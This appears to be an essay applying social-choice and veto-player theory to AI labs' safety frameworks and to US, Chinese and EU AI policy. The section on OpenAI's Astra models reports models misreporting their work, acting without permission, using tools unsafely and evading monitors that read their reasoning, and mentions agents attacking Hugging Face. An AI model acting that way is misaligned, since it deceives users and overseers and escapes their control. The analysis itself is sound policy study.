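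The votes in the table prove this for three reviewers. Two of them accept that the model is dangerous, two that the safeguards are inadequate, and two that the lab may release the model. Under the conditions, only the number of supporters matters, so the lab must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. Rejecting all three is also a contradiction, because denying that the lab may release the model implies that both premises are true. Adding one reviewer who votes yes throughout and one who votes no throughout gives each statement one more supporter, so the proof works for any odd number of at least three. With an even number, half the reviewers could think that the lab must withhold the model and half that it may release it, and the lab would have to accept both of these opposite statements or reject both.

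The third condition resembles Arrow's independence condition, and organisations can give it up more easily than the others. List and Pettit (2004) compare their theorem with earlier results on preferences.

### Voting on premises or on the conclusion

In a premise-based procedure, the reviewers vote only on the two conditions and the decision follows from those votes, so this lab withholds the model. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on what to do, so the lab releases it. Neither procedure produces a contradiction, but the same opinions lead to opposite decisions. A modeller who knows every reviewer's opinions therefore still needs to know which procedure the lab uses.

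Premise-based procedures give reasons that outsiders can check, which suits a safety framework, but they can also produce a decision that every member opposes. List and Pettit imagine a company whose three employee-owners must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The sacrifice makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard works and the loss is bearable. Each employee doubts a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But a majority accepts each premise, so a premise-based vote would approve the sacrifice.

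Reviewers can also manipulate such votes. Reviewer 2 thinks it is acceptable to release the model, and he can get the release approved by voting that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even though he believes it has it. Someone also has to decide which statements count as premises, and List and Pettit point out that people disagree about this, since one person may start from a statement that another treats as a conclusion. A product manager who is sure that a model is fit for release might infer that its safeguards must be adequate.

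A lab can also avoid the dilemma if its reviewers can be ordered in a line so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. The middle reviewer's judgments then prevail and are consistent. The lab can also let one person decide, or require a larger majority, which must exceed two thirds when there are three statements. Three reviewers would then have to be unanimous, and in the example they would reach no verdict on any statement. A framework with such a rule needs a default, and whether the default is to release the model or withhold it matters a great deal.

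### Whether an organised group is an agent

A group can also contradict its own earlier decisions. In List and Pettit's example, a political party promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. A lab may adopt a rule in January to withhold any model that has a certain capability without adequate safeguards, find that capability in a model in June, and judge its safeguards inadequate in September, with a different majority each time. In October it must either withhold the model against the wishes of most of its members or reverse an earlier decision.

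In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argue that a group organised to deal with such conflicts can be a rational agent in its own right. They define an agent as a system that has beliefs and goals and generally acts on them consistently. A group can meet this standard if it checks each new vote against its record and corrects contradictions. Its view on a question may then differ from every member's, as with the pay sacrifice. This supports the literal reading of group preferences, on which a lab has aims of its own.

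Lars Moen objected in 2023 that this account neglects strategic voting. If reviewer 2 votes against his own belief to secure a release, the lab's official view will be that the model is harmless. An analyst who treats the lab as an agent will think the lab weighed the evidence and found no danger, and may expect the same verdict on the next model even if reviewer 2 has left.

List and Pettit's book contains a reply to the worry that individuals' attitudes fully explain what a group does. A group's attitude can stay the same while the individual attitudes behind it vary. If the lab would have withheld the model whoever sat on the panel, listing the panel members' private motives adds nothing useful to the explanation. This is a good reply when the lab's behaviour stays the same through changes of staff, which depends on the lab. A framework helps make a lab an agent in List and Pettit's sense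 if it constrains the people who currently run the lab, but it helps much less if they can rewrite it whenever it gets in their way.

### Why a mixed group changes its plans

Differences in patience give a group a reason to rewrite its rules. Suppose two equally powerful blocs value benefits in the same way, but the patient bloc multiplies a benefit's value by 0.9 for each year of delay and the impatient bloc multiplies it by 0.5.

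| Bloc | Weight on a benefit now | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Impatient | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average | 1 | 0.7 | 0.53 |

The lab can release a model now for a benefit of 10, or spend a year making it safer and then get 13.5. Waiting is worth 13.5 × 0.7 = 9.45, so the lab releases now. If the same choice is a year away, releasing then is worth 10 × 0.7 = 7 and waiting another year is worth 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so the lab plans to wait. After the year has passed, it faces the original choice and releases immediately.

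Neither bloc has changed its mind about whether to wait. But the impatient bloc cares so little about distant years that the patient bloc largely decides the lab's plans for those years. The lab needs a benefit of about 14.3 to wait a year starting today, but only about 11.1 for the same delay starting ten years from now. It can therefore support a promise to pause in the future and then not support the pause when it is due.

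In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2015) proved that the problem extends beyond averaging. If members discount the future differently and share the same stream of benefits, every non-dictatorial way of combining their utilities that respects unanimity is time-inconsistent. In a 2011 version of the article, they also report laboratory experiments in which one person chose payments for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners favoured the present in this way, and fewer than 2 per cent were consistent over time.

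Majority voting does not solve the problem either. If the only choice is between a smaller benefit now and a larger one later, the director with the middle discount factor decides. When plans spread benefits over several dates, majority preferences can cycle. The table shows the value of three plans to directors with three different discount factors.

| Plan | Factor 0.5 | Factor 0.7 | Factor 0.9 |
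|---|---|---|---|
| 10 now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 14.4 next year | 7.2 | 10.08 | 12.96 |
| 5 now and 10 in two years | 7.5 | 9.9 | 13.1 |

Two directors prefer 10 now to the split plan, two prefer the split plan to 14.4 next year, and two prefer 14.4 next year to 10 now.

A group can avoid Jackson and Yariv's result because their idea of time consistency combines two requirements, which *Collective intertemporal choice* separates. Time consistency, in its narrower sense, means that a plan that is best when the group makes it is still best later. Time invariance means that the group's preferences look the same from every date. The lab in the example can keep to its plans if it gives up time invariance and keeps using the weights from the day it made the plans. A year later it would still compare 7 with 7.16 and wait.

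Keeping the old weights has the same effect as giving the patient bloc 64 per cent of the power after one year and 76 per cent after two. Few organisations transfer power to their most patient members on such a schedule, but a framework that the lab cannot easily change could have the same effect on particular decisions. Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups which share decisions will reverse themselves unless they have such commitment devices.

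A lab with time-inconsistent preferences would be expected to relax a promise as it comes due, even if it has learned nothing relevant. Actual frameworks can be checked for this pattern, and for signs of new information or a shift in power.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implied that Anthropic would temporarily pause training if its scaling "outstrips our ability to comply with the necessary safety procedures". Each capability level had a matching set of safeguards. Anthropic put the third set into effect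 in May 2025 and left the higher ones largely undefined.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. It promises to delay development in only two situations, both of which involve models that could greatly accelerate research:

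- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

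These promises read like part of a list of best responses to rivals' actions. Anthropic promises to be careful if its rivals are careful and promises much less if they race, as a player in a coordination game would. The old promise was closer to that of a player who prefers to be careful whatever its rivals do.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly. Third, some of the strictest safeguards, such as a level of security that the research organisation RAND called "currently not possible", might be impossible for one company to achieve. The new policy adds that if one developer paused while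 others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

Critics mostly objected that Anthropic had broken its promise. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers thought the company had gone back on its commitments, and that some no longer placed any value on such commitments from any lab. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic replied that Anthropic employees had told him exactly this more than a dozen times. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive responds that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

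The timing fits time inconsistency. Anthropic made the promise when very dangerous models seemed years away, kept the part it could manage, and withdrew the rest before having to fulfil it. But a single actor with ordinary preferences might have done the same. Anthropic had hoped that its policy would encourage rivals to adopt similar ones, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months. By then the promise had brought one of its main benefits, while most of its burdens were still to come.

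New information probably explains more. Anthropic says it had expected the strictest safeguards to require help from governments, and hoped the dangers would be obvious by the time it needed those safeguards. By 2026 it had reason to doubt that governments would help or that the dangers would be obvious in time. A person who plans to stop along with everyone else may sensibly drop the plan after learning that the others will carry on. This is only a partial defence, because it was easy to foresee in 2023 that rivals might not stop. From October 2024, a footnote in the policy even allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

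There is less evidence of a shift in power. Dario Amodei led the company at both dates. If commercial staff had taken control, we would expect them to have loosened other rules too, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 introduced regular public reports on risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report if a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models are dangerous anyway.

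Still, Anthropic had grown quickly, and a large change in its membership could matter even without a struggle for control. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, inconsistency may be inevitable for someone who changes so much over time that no lasting concerns connect their choices. A modeller might do better to treat Anthropic in 2023 and Anthropic in 2026 as two players.

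In version 3.0, Anthropic also moved away from a premise-based procedure. Earlier versions listed the controls that each threshold required. The company now considers such lists too rigid for future models and asks for a strong overall argument that the risk is under control. Its reports must also explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. An overall judgment is easier to adapt to unexpected developments, but it makes contradictions between decisions harder to show.

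Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and gave the trust the power to request outside reviews. In May it rewrote the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A model had previously reached the threshold if it could significantly help a team of moderate means. A model now has to be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists, which seems harder. In July Anthropic decided not to count its threshold for automated research as crossed if AI tools were greatly speeding up the work but the overall pace of progress stayed the same.

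Anthropic says these changes make the thresholds match the dangers it has in mind, and that may well be true. But a lab that adjusts its thresholds as its models approach them may never have to break a rule. An outsider who checks only whether the lab followed its policy would miss the adjustments.

Anthropic later acted more cautiously than the February text required. In November 2026, it postponed its next training run and stopped the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also did well on some of its non-binding goals. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months early. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026)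 describes its plan for a policy on the pace of research itself. Anthropic could still pause after dropping its promise to do so, so a modeller who relied on the February text alone would have underestimated its caution that autumn.

### OpenAI and the Astra models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks before deploying it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, recommends what those safeguards should be.

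The Critical threshold first became relevant in August 2026, while OpenAI was developing its Astra model. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. By 1 September, OpenAI had run more tests and confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

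OpenAI restricted access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools and prepared a version for wider use. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. The wider release followed later that month.

New information is the simplest explanation for these decisions. OpenAI added precautions as the evidence of danger grew, under a rule it had written before Astra existed. Time inconsistency would instead predict that a lab relaxes its rule when compliance becomes difficult. OpenAI did begin to rewrite the framework that August, but the changes described in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) included new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20 per cent, so the company was not simply making compliance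 easier.

However, the case is a weak test of whether the framework binds OpenAI, because the company decides when safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI accepted that Astra was dangerous and judged that its new safeguards were good enough for a release. A more commercially minded leadership could have applied a lower standard and still followed the same text. It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI strengthened its safeguards because of new information or because of a shift in power within the company. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave both Astra's test results and its agents' attack on Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. The attack was evidence of danger, but it may also have given the company's safety staff more influence.

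In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. In ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent but did not stay within its instructions reliably enough.

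None of Jain's reasons for holding the model back referred to a High or Critical threshold, so the decision seems to have gone beyond what the framework required. It therefore reveals more about what OpenAI's leaders wanted, but not whether they were protecting the public or the product. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the "normal course" of business because the model would not have been good for users. Customers do not want software that misreports its work, so even a company that cared only about revenue might have made the same decision. The bad test results are enough to explain it, even if neither the company's patience nor who held power had changed.

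The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November is a better comparison. According to OpenAI's own assessment, quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

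OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about its work, then released a successor that was worse than GPT-6 Astra in a similar respect. These decisions are consistent if GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than the successor, or if safeguards had improved enough by November. If the two models had similar scores and safeguards, something other than the test results must have changed between September and November, such as commercial pressure or who had the most say. Scores for both models on the same tests would help to settle the question.

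OpenAI also changed who takes part in such decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee may oversee them. The company admits that these requirements slow its releases. The Business Times' *OpenAI scraps debut of AI model as it sets new guardrails* reports that the company also proposed letting senior leaders veto some activities.

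Giving more people a veto over releases makes a hasty release less likely, but it does not stop the framework from being weakened. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto an amendment, so the board could weaken a rule shortly before it would require a pause. A framework can bind a lab over time only if someone who would still want the pause when it comes due can veto amendments.

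## Governments with several decision makers

Most governments give more than one decision maker a veto over policy changes, whereas few labs give one to anyone outside management. An international agreement on AI might need approval from a president, a legislature and the officials who would carry it out. Political scientists have therefore built models in which several players, each with consistent preferences, jointly determine a country's policy. In *Foreign Policy Analysis and Rational Choice Models*, Bueno de Mesquita points out that rational choice theory neither requires nor rules out a unitary state. He traces the habit of assuming one to scholars who studied European monarchies and equated the national interest with whatever the monarch wanted.

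### Two-level games

Robert Putnam argued that a leader in an international negotiation plays two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with groups at home. His main example in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) is the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, Japan promised to pursue faster growth, and the United States promised to end price controls on domestic oil. In each government, a powerful minority already favoured the policy foreigners were demanding but could not win the argument at home. Helmut Schmidt, the German chancellor, pretended to be reluctant but privately welcomed the pressure.

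Germany had no single position before that summit. Putnam thought such division was normal, and suggested treating "the state" as a plural noun. He cites Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who began with the usual assumption of unitary actors but found that top decision makers were divided in half of the international crises they studied.

In Putnam's model, the negotiators first reach a tentative agreement, and groups at home then accept or reject it without changes. The win-set is the set of agreements that would gain enough support at home. If several players each have a veto, the win-set contains the agreements that all of them prefer to the status quo.

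Suppose a country can set limits on AI anywhere from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a full halt), and currently has none. Its executive's ideal point is 4, its legislature's is 2, and each likes a policy less the further it lies from that point. The executive will accept anything between 0 and 8, because nothing in that range is further from 4 than the status quo is. For the same reason, the legislature will accept anything between 0 and 4. Both have to agree, so the win-set runs from 0 to 4. (At the ends of a range, a player is indifferent, and the example assumes that it says yes.)

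A rival that insists on limits of at least 3 can therefore get a deal. If the legislature's ideal point is 1, it accepts nothing above 2, so there is no deal, even though the executive's preferences have not changed. A rival that considered only the executive's preferences would expect an agreement in both cases.

The win-set also depends on what happens if the talks fail. Putnam observes that people who lose little without an agreement will accept fewer agreements. Suppose an accident convinces the legislature with an ideal point of 1 that having no agreement is as bad as a policy three points from that point. It will then accept anything up to 4, which makes the deal possible again even though the legislature's ideal point has not moved.

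### How a constraint can help a negotiator

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain power from being visibly unable to make concessions. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

Suppose the rival in the example will accept any limits of 3 or higher, and the two sides always settle halfway between the lowest and highest policies that everyone accepts.

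| Legislature | Policies everyone accepts | Result | Distance from the executive's ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 to 8 | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Ideal point 2 | 3 to 4 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Ideal point 1.5 | 3 only | 3 | 1 |
| Ideal point 1 | none | 0 (no deal) | 4 |

The executive does better with a legislature whose ideal point is 2 than with no legislature, because the rival can no longer push for limits stricter than the executive wants. But if the legislature is even slightly more reluctant than that, the executive gets its worst result in the table. Schelling warned that this kind of commitment can lead to stalemate. Negotiators also have a reason to exaggerate opposition at home, so a rival may not believe them when the opposition is real.

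Domestic vetoes can also stop a leader from keeping a promise. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from the prisoner's dilemma, where a player defects because it gains by doing so. The two are hard to tell apart from outside, and a leader who cheats may blame the legislature. Inspections and penalties can deter cheating, but they are much less useful when a leader who wants to comply lacks the votes.

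### Shared power and veto players

Helen Milner's *Interests, Institutions, and Information* (1997) gives a more formal account. It describes domestic politics as a polyarchy, in which several groups share power over decisions, often unequally. The players are the executive, the legislature and interest groups. The result depends on how far their preferences differ, which of them can propose, amend or reject a policy, and what each of them knows.

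Interest groups matter partly because they inform legislators, who usually know less about an agreement than the executive that negotiated it. If a developer known for opposing most regulation endorses an AI agreement, a legislator can infer that it will not burden the industry much. An endorsement from a group whose interests legislators know can lead them to approve an agreement they would otherwise have rejected out of caution.

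Milner concluded that international cooperation becomes less likely as the preferences of domestic players diverge. Putnam thought division could sometimes make cooperation easier. To adapt his example, suppose deal A limits military uses of AI and deal B limits the training of very large models. Among the voters, 45 per cent want A but prefer no deal to B. Another 45 per cent want B but prefer no deal to A. The other 10 per cent prefer B to A, and A to no deal. Either deal would beat no deal by 55 to 45, so the negotiators have two to choose from. If 90 per cent of the voters wanted A and rejected B, only A could pass.

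That result depends on everyone voting in a single body. If the two larger groups controlled separate bodies, each with a veto, one body would reject A, the other would reject B, and neither deal would pass. Putnam and Milner therefore disagree less than they seem to, because division can widen the choice of deals when one majority decides but is more likely to block them when power is split among several institutions.

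George Tsebelis's *Veto Players* (2002) compares political systems by who can veto a change in policy. It distinguishes institutional veto players, which a constitution creates, from partisan ones, such as the parties in a governing coalition. Policy is generally harder to change when there are more veto players and when their preferences are further apart. But a new veto player makes no difference if its ideal point lies between those of two existing ones on a single line, such as the scale of AI limits, because it will accept any change that both of them accept.

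Tsebelis starts with the vetoes that exist, whereas the theorems on acyclic rules derive vetoes from abstract conditions. He still has to decide when a large body counts as one player. A legislature that decides a single issue by simple majority may act on its median member's preferences, but a different member is decisive when a treaty needs two thirds of the Senate. Giving a legislature one ideal point therefore assumes that its members disagree along a single dimension and that they use a particular voting rule.

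### Changes of president

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Among other things, it required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

This reversal is poor evidence of conflict within the government, because two presidents wanted different things and each used his office to get his way. It does show that the United States did not have stable preferences from 2023 to 2025, so a modeller would do better to treat it as two players, one before that January and one after.

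The veto player model helps explain why the change was so easy. Suppose limits stand at 3 and a new president wants them at 0. If his predecessor imposed them by executive order, he can remove them alone. If they are in a statute, he needs the legislature's agreement. A legislature whose ideal point is 2 will accept nothing below 1, because it would prefer to keep the limits at 3. If its ideal point is 3, it will accept no change. A foreign government should therefore put less trust in a promise that rests on an executive order than in one that Congress has written into law, even if the president who makes it is sincere.

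### Chip exports under one president

When the US government decides whether to allow sales of AI chips to China, it weighs open trade against the risk that China will use the chips for military purposes or catch up in AI. In April 2025, the Trump administration imposed a licence requirement that stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export limits. In July it agreed to grant licences, and in December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the considerably more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

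All of this happened under the same president, but a unitary actor could have done it too, because a person can change his mind after hearing an argument, or in return for money, and still have coherent preferences. The United States was negotiating with China over rare earths in the summer of 2025, so permission to sell the H20 may have been part of a trade. Caputo and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had largely persuaded Trump that selling China less powerful chips would keep it dependent on American technology. The administration also demanded a 25 per cent tariff on H200 sales.

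The enforcement of the remaining limits is better evidence of divided control. According to Caputo and Curi, Trump approved action against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's advanced chips to China in May, in August and on 5 November 2026. The Commerce Department, which administers export controls, had still not acted when they reported on 11 November. At the 5 November meeting, the secretaries of the Treasury, State and Defense and the US Trade Representative wanted to act, and only the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, objected. Trump told them to get it done, but outside the Oval Office Lutnick reportedly offered to develop some options and come back.

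Two days after that report, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained publicly that the other departments had wanted for months to put Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on an export control list, but that Commerce "has the pen" (Catalini and Rugaber, 2026, *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips to China*). Megaspeed had said there was no evidence it had illicitly shipped chips to China.

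Commerce has no formal veto, since a president can give its secretary orders or dismiss him. But if these accounts are right, its control over drafting worked like a veto for six months. An analyst who counted only the veto players in the Constitution would have expected the curbs in May.

Trump may instead have been content with the delay. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had earlier met the president privately to change his mind. When reporters asked Trump about the divisions shortly before his trip to China, he replied that you would not want to insult China just before getting there, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In December he was still praising Lutnick's work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Frustration mounts on Capitol Hill* (2026). If Lutnick was doing what Trump privately preferred, the administration was closer to a unitary actor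 than his opponents suggested.

The evidence does not settle this. Caputo and Curi relied on six unnamed sources, some of whom were plainly exasperated with Lutnick, and his department denied that Bessent had confronted him. Bessent's public complaint confirms that the departments disagreed, but it doesn't establish what Trump wanted. Bessent said the president had made it very clear that China should get nothing above Nvidia's H100, but the administration was allowing licensed sales of the more capable H200.

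Commerce tightened the rules on 16 November, after the dispute became public. Exporters now needed licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States were exempt. The change was meant to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in other countries.

Members of Congress were not satisfied. IBTimes UK's *'Potentially Telling': Tim Scott Threatens to Subpoena Lutnick* reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had disclosed that Commerce approved sales of more than 850,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, some of which the Pentagon had linked to China's military. The Straits Times' *White House says Lutnick to testify about Nvidia exports before Senate committee* reported that the Senate committee's chairman, Tim Scott, a Republican like the president, was prepared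 to compel Lutnick to appear. Lutnick then agreed to testify behind closed doors on 17 December.

A hearing can make a lax export rule harder to defend, although it cannot tighten the rule. The dispute also shows that conflict within a government can occur without a change of government, because members of the same administration, and of the same party, opposed each other under the same president.

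### State laws and a voluntary accord

American states also make AI policy. In September 2025, California required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state, and New York enacted a similar law that December. Some federal politicians have tried to prevent such laws. A 2025 budget bill included a provision meant to stop states from regulating AI for up to ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In December, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal funding.

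An executive order can't repeal a state law, so Trump still needed judges or Congress to agree with him. Veto player models usually represent who can stop a change, but in a federal country it also matters who can start one. California can add a limit without federal approval. The president needs majorities in both houses, and usually 60 votes in the Senate, to remove it by legislation. American developers can therefore face stricter rules than the president or Congress would choose, and a modeller who equates the country with its president will miss those rules.

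Trump's own position is easier to reconcile with a single set of preferences, since he could want some precautions but no binding rules. In late September 2026, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. He also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He called the technology almost completely good, but added that "we have to watch it".

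On the scale from 0 to 10, such a president might have an ideal point of 0.5. He would accept nothing above 1, and a more cautious legislature would not enlarge the win-set. The president's limit matters because Republicans lost ground in the November 2026 midterm elections, and some Democrats want far stricter limits. Representative Yassamin Ansari, for instance, called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Supporters of such a law would need two thirds of both houses to pass it over the president's objection. Putnam's simplest model leaves out the negotiator's own preferences and assumes he only wants a deal that people at home will ratify.

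### Ministries, party bodies and firms in China

China looks like a better case for the unitary state, at least at the top. The Communist Party controls the legislature, the courts and the army, and Xi Jinping leads the party, so the country has perhaps one veto player by Tsebelis's method. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found extensive bargaining at lower levels in their study of energy policy, *Policy Making in China* (1988). Ministries and provinces often have the same rank, so neither can order the other to cooperate, and a project can stall until they strike a deal or somebody senior intervenes. Scholars call this pattern fragmented authoritarianism.

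*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, describes a process in which scholars, think tanks and companies propose ideas, and party and state bodies select and reshape them. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which is also the office of a party commission, led the early rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and chatbots. These technologies affect what people read and see, which the agency already oversaw. Other bodies, including the science and industry ministries, had their own interests in AI.

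China's rules on generative AI changed a good deal before they took effect. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 required generated content to be true and accurate. Companies and scholars objected that no provider could guarantee this. The final version, published in July, asked providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted systems not offered to the public. Six other bodies issued it jointly with the Cyberspace Administration, including the commission responsible for economic planning.

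This looks like a bargain in which bodies concerned with growth won concessions from one concerned with control. A single careful regulator could also behave this way, because regulators publish drafts to learn what is wrong with them. Chinese officials seldom argue in public as Bessent and Lutnick did, so outsiders have to infer most disagreements from the texts. The lack of visible conflict in Beijing is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

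Firms in China can influence rules but cannot block them. In the summer of 2025, after Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 chip again, Chinese authorities summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged domestic companies from buying the chip, which several large technology companies had wanted. A researcher who gives "China" a single demand for American chips in a race model would have to choose between the firms' preference and the regulators', and in that case the regulators' preference was the better guide.

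Putnam's idea of ratification applies to such a system too, because he includes any decision, formal or not, that is necessary to carry out an agreement. His example is Japan in 1930, when the military had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty. An agreement to limit military AI would depend on China's army. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Xi commands the army and could probably overrule its objections, but he would still rely on officers to report honestly how much they leave to AI.

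### The European Union's delay

In the European Union's ordinary lawmaking, the European Commission proposes laws, and either the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, can veto them. The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, but the new dates, in December 2027 and August 2028, became law only six days before the old deadline.

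The EU postponed a central part of the Act two years after adopting it, even though such a system should find it hard to reverse itself. The 2024 elections had moved Parliament to the right, which may have changed the position of one veto player. The deadline probably mattered too, because the technical standards were not ready. Without an agreement, companies would have had to comply without knowing exactly how. Institutions that disagreed about how strict the rules should be could still agree that this would be worse than a delay. In Putnam's terms, the win-set was larger because the consequences of not agreeing were so bad.

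### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round took place before Biden left office. In September 2026, after Xi visited Washington, the two governments announced a new dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents and to hold the next exchange by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in their name for the technology. The White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while the Chinese text used "AI".

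Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said the technology must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA noted that no written statement issued after the talks included that agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had made a narrower but public commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use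 nuclear weapons.

The incident channel will not be of much use until each government makes changes at home. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo says that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Setting up the domestic system is ratification in Putnam's broad sense, even though nobody has signed a treaty. In the United States, it also involves the dispute over state laws, because California already requires companies to report such incidents, but to its own emergency services office.

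Small win-sets could explain these modest results. An agreement to talk barely changes the status quo, so few people at home have a reason to block it. But two unitary states in a close race might also have agreed to very little. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says that the United States is ahead in AI and that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the September summit may already have achieved about as much as the relationship allows. His explanation doesn't involve domestic politics, so the modest results are consistent with both kinds of model.

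China's response to the chip rule of 16 November is a better comparison. The Commerce Department issued the rule three days before Trump met Xi. Anyone who treated the United States as one actor would naturally infer that Trump had chosen to pressure Beijing just before the summit. China's government condemned the rule and threatened countermeasures, but Xi broke with long-standing practice by greeting Trump at the airport.

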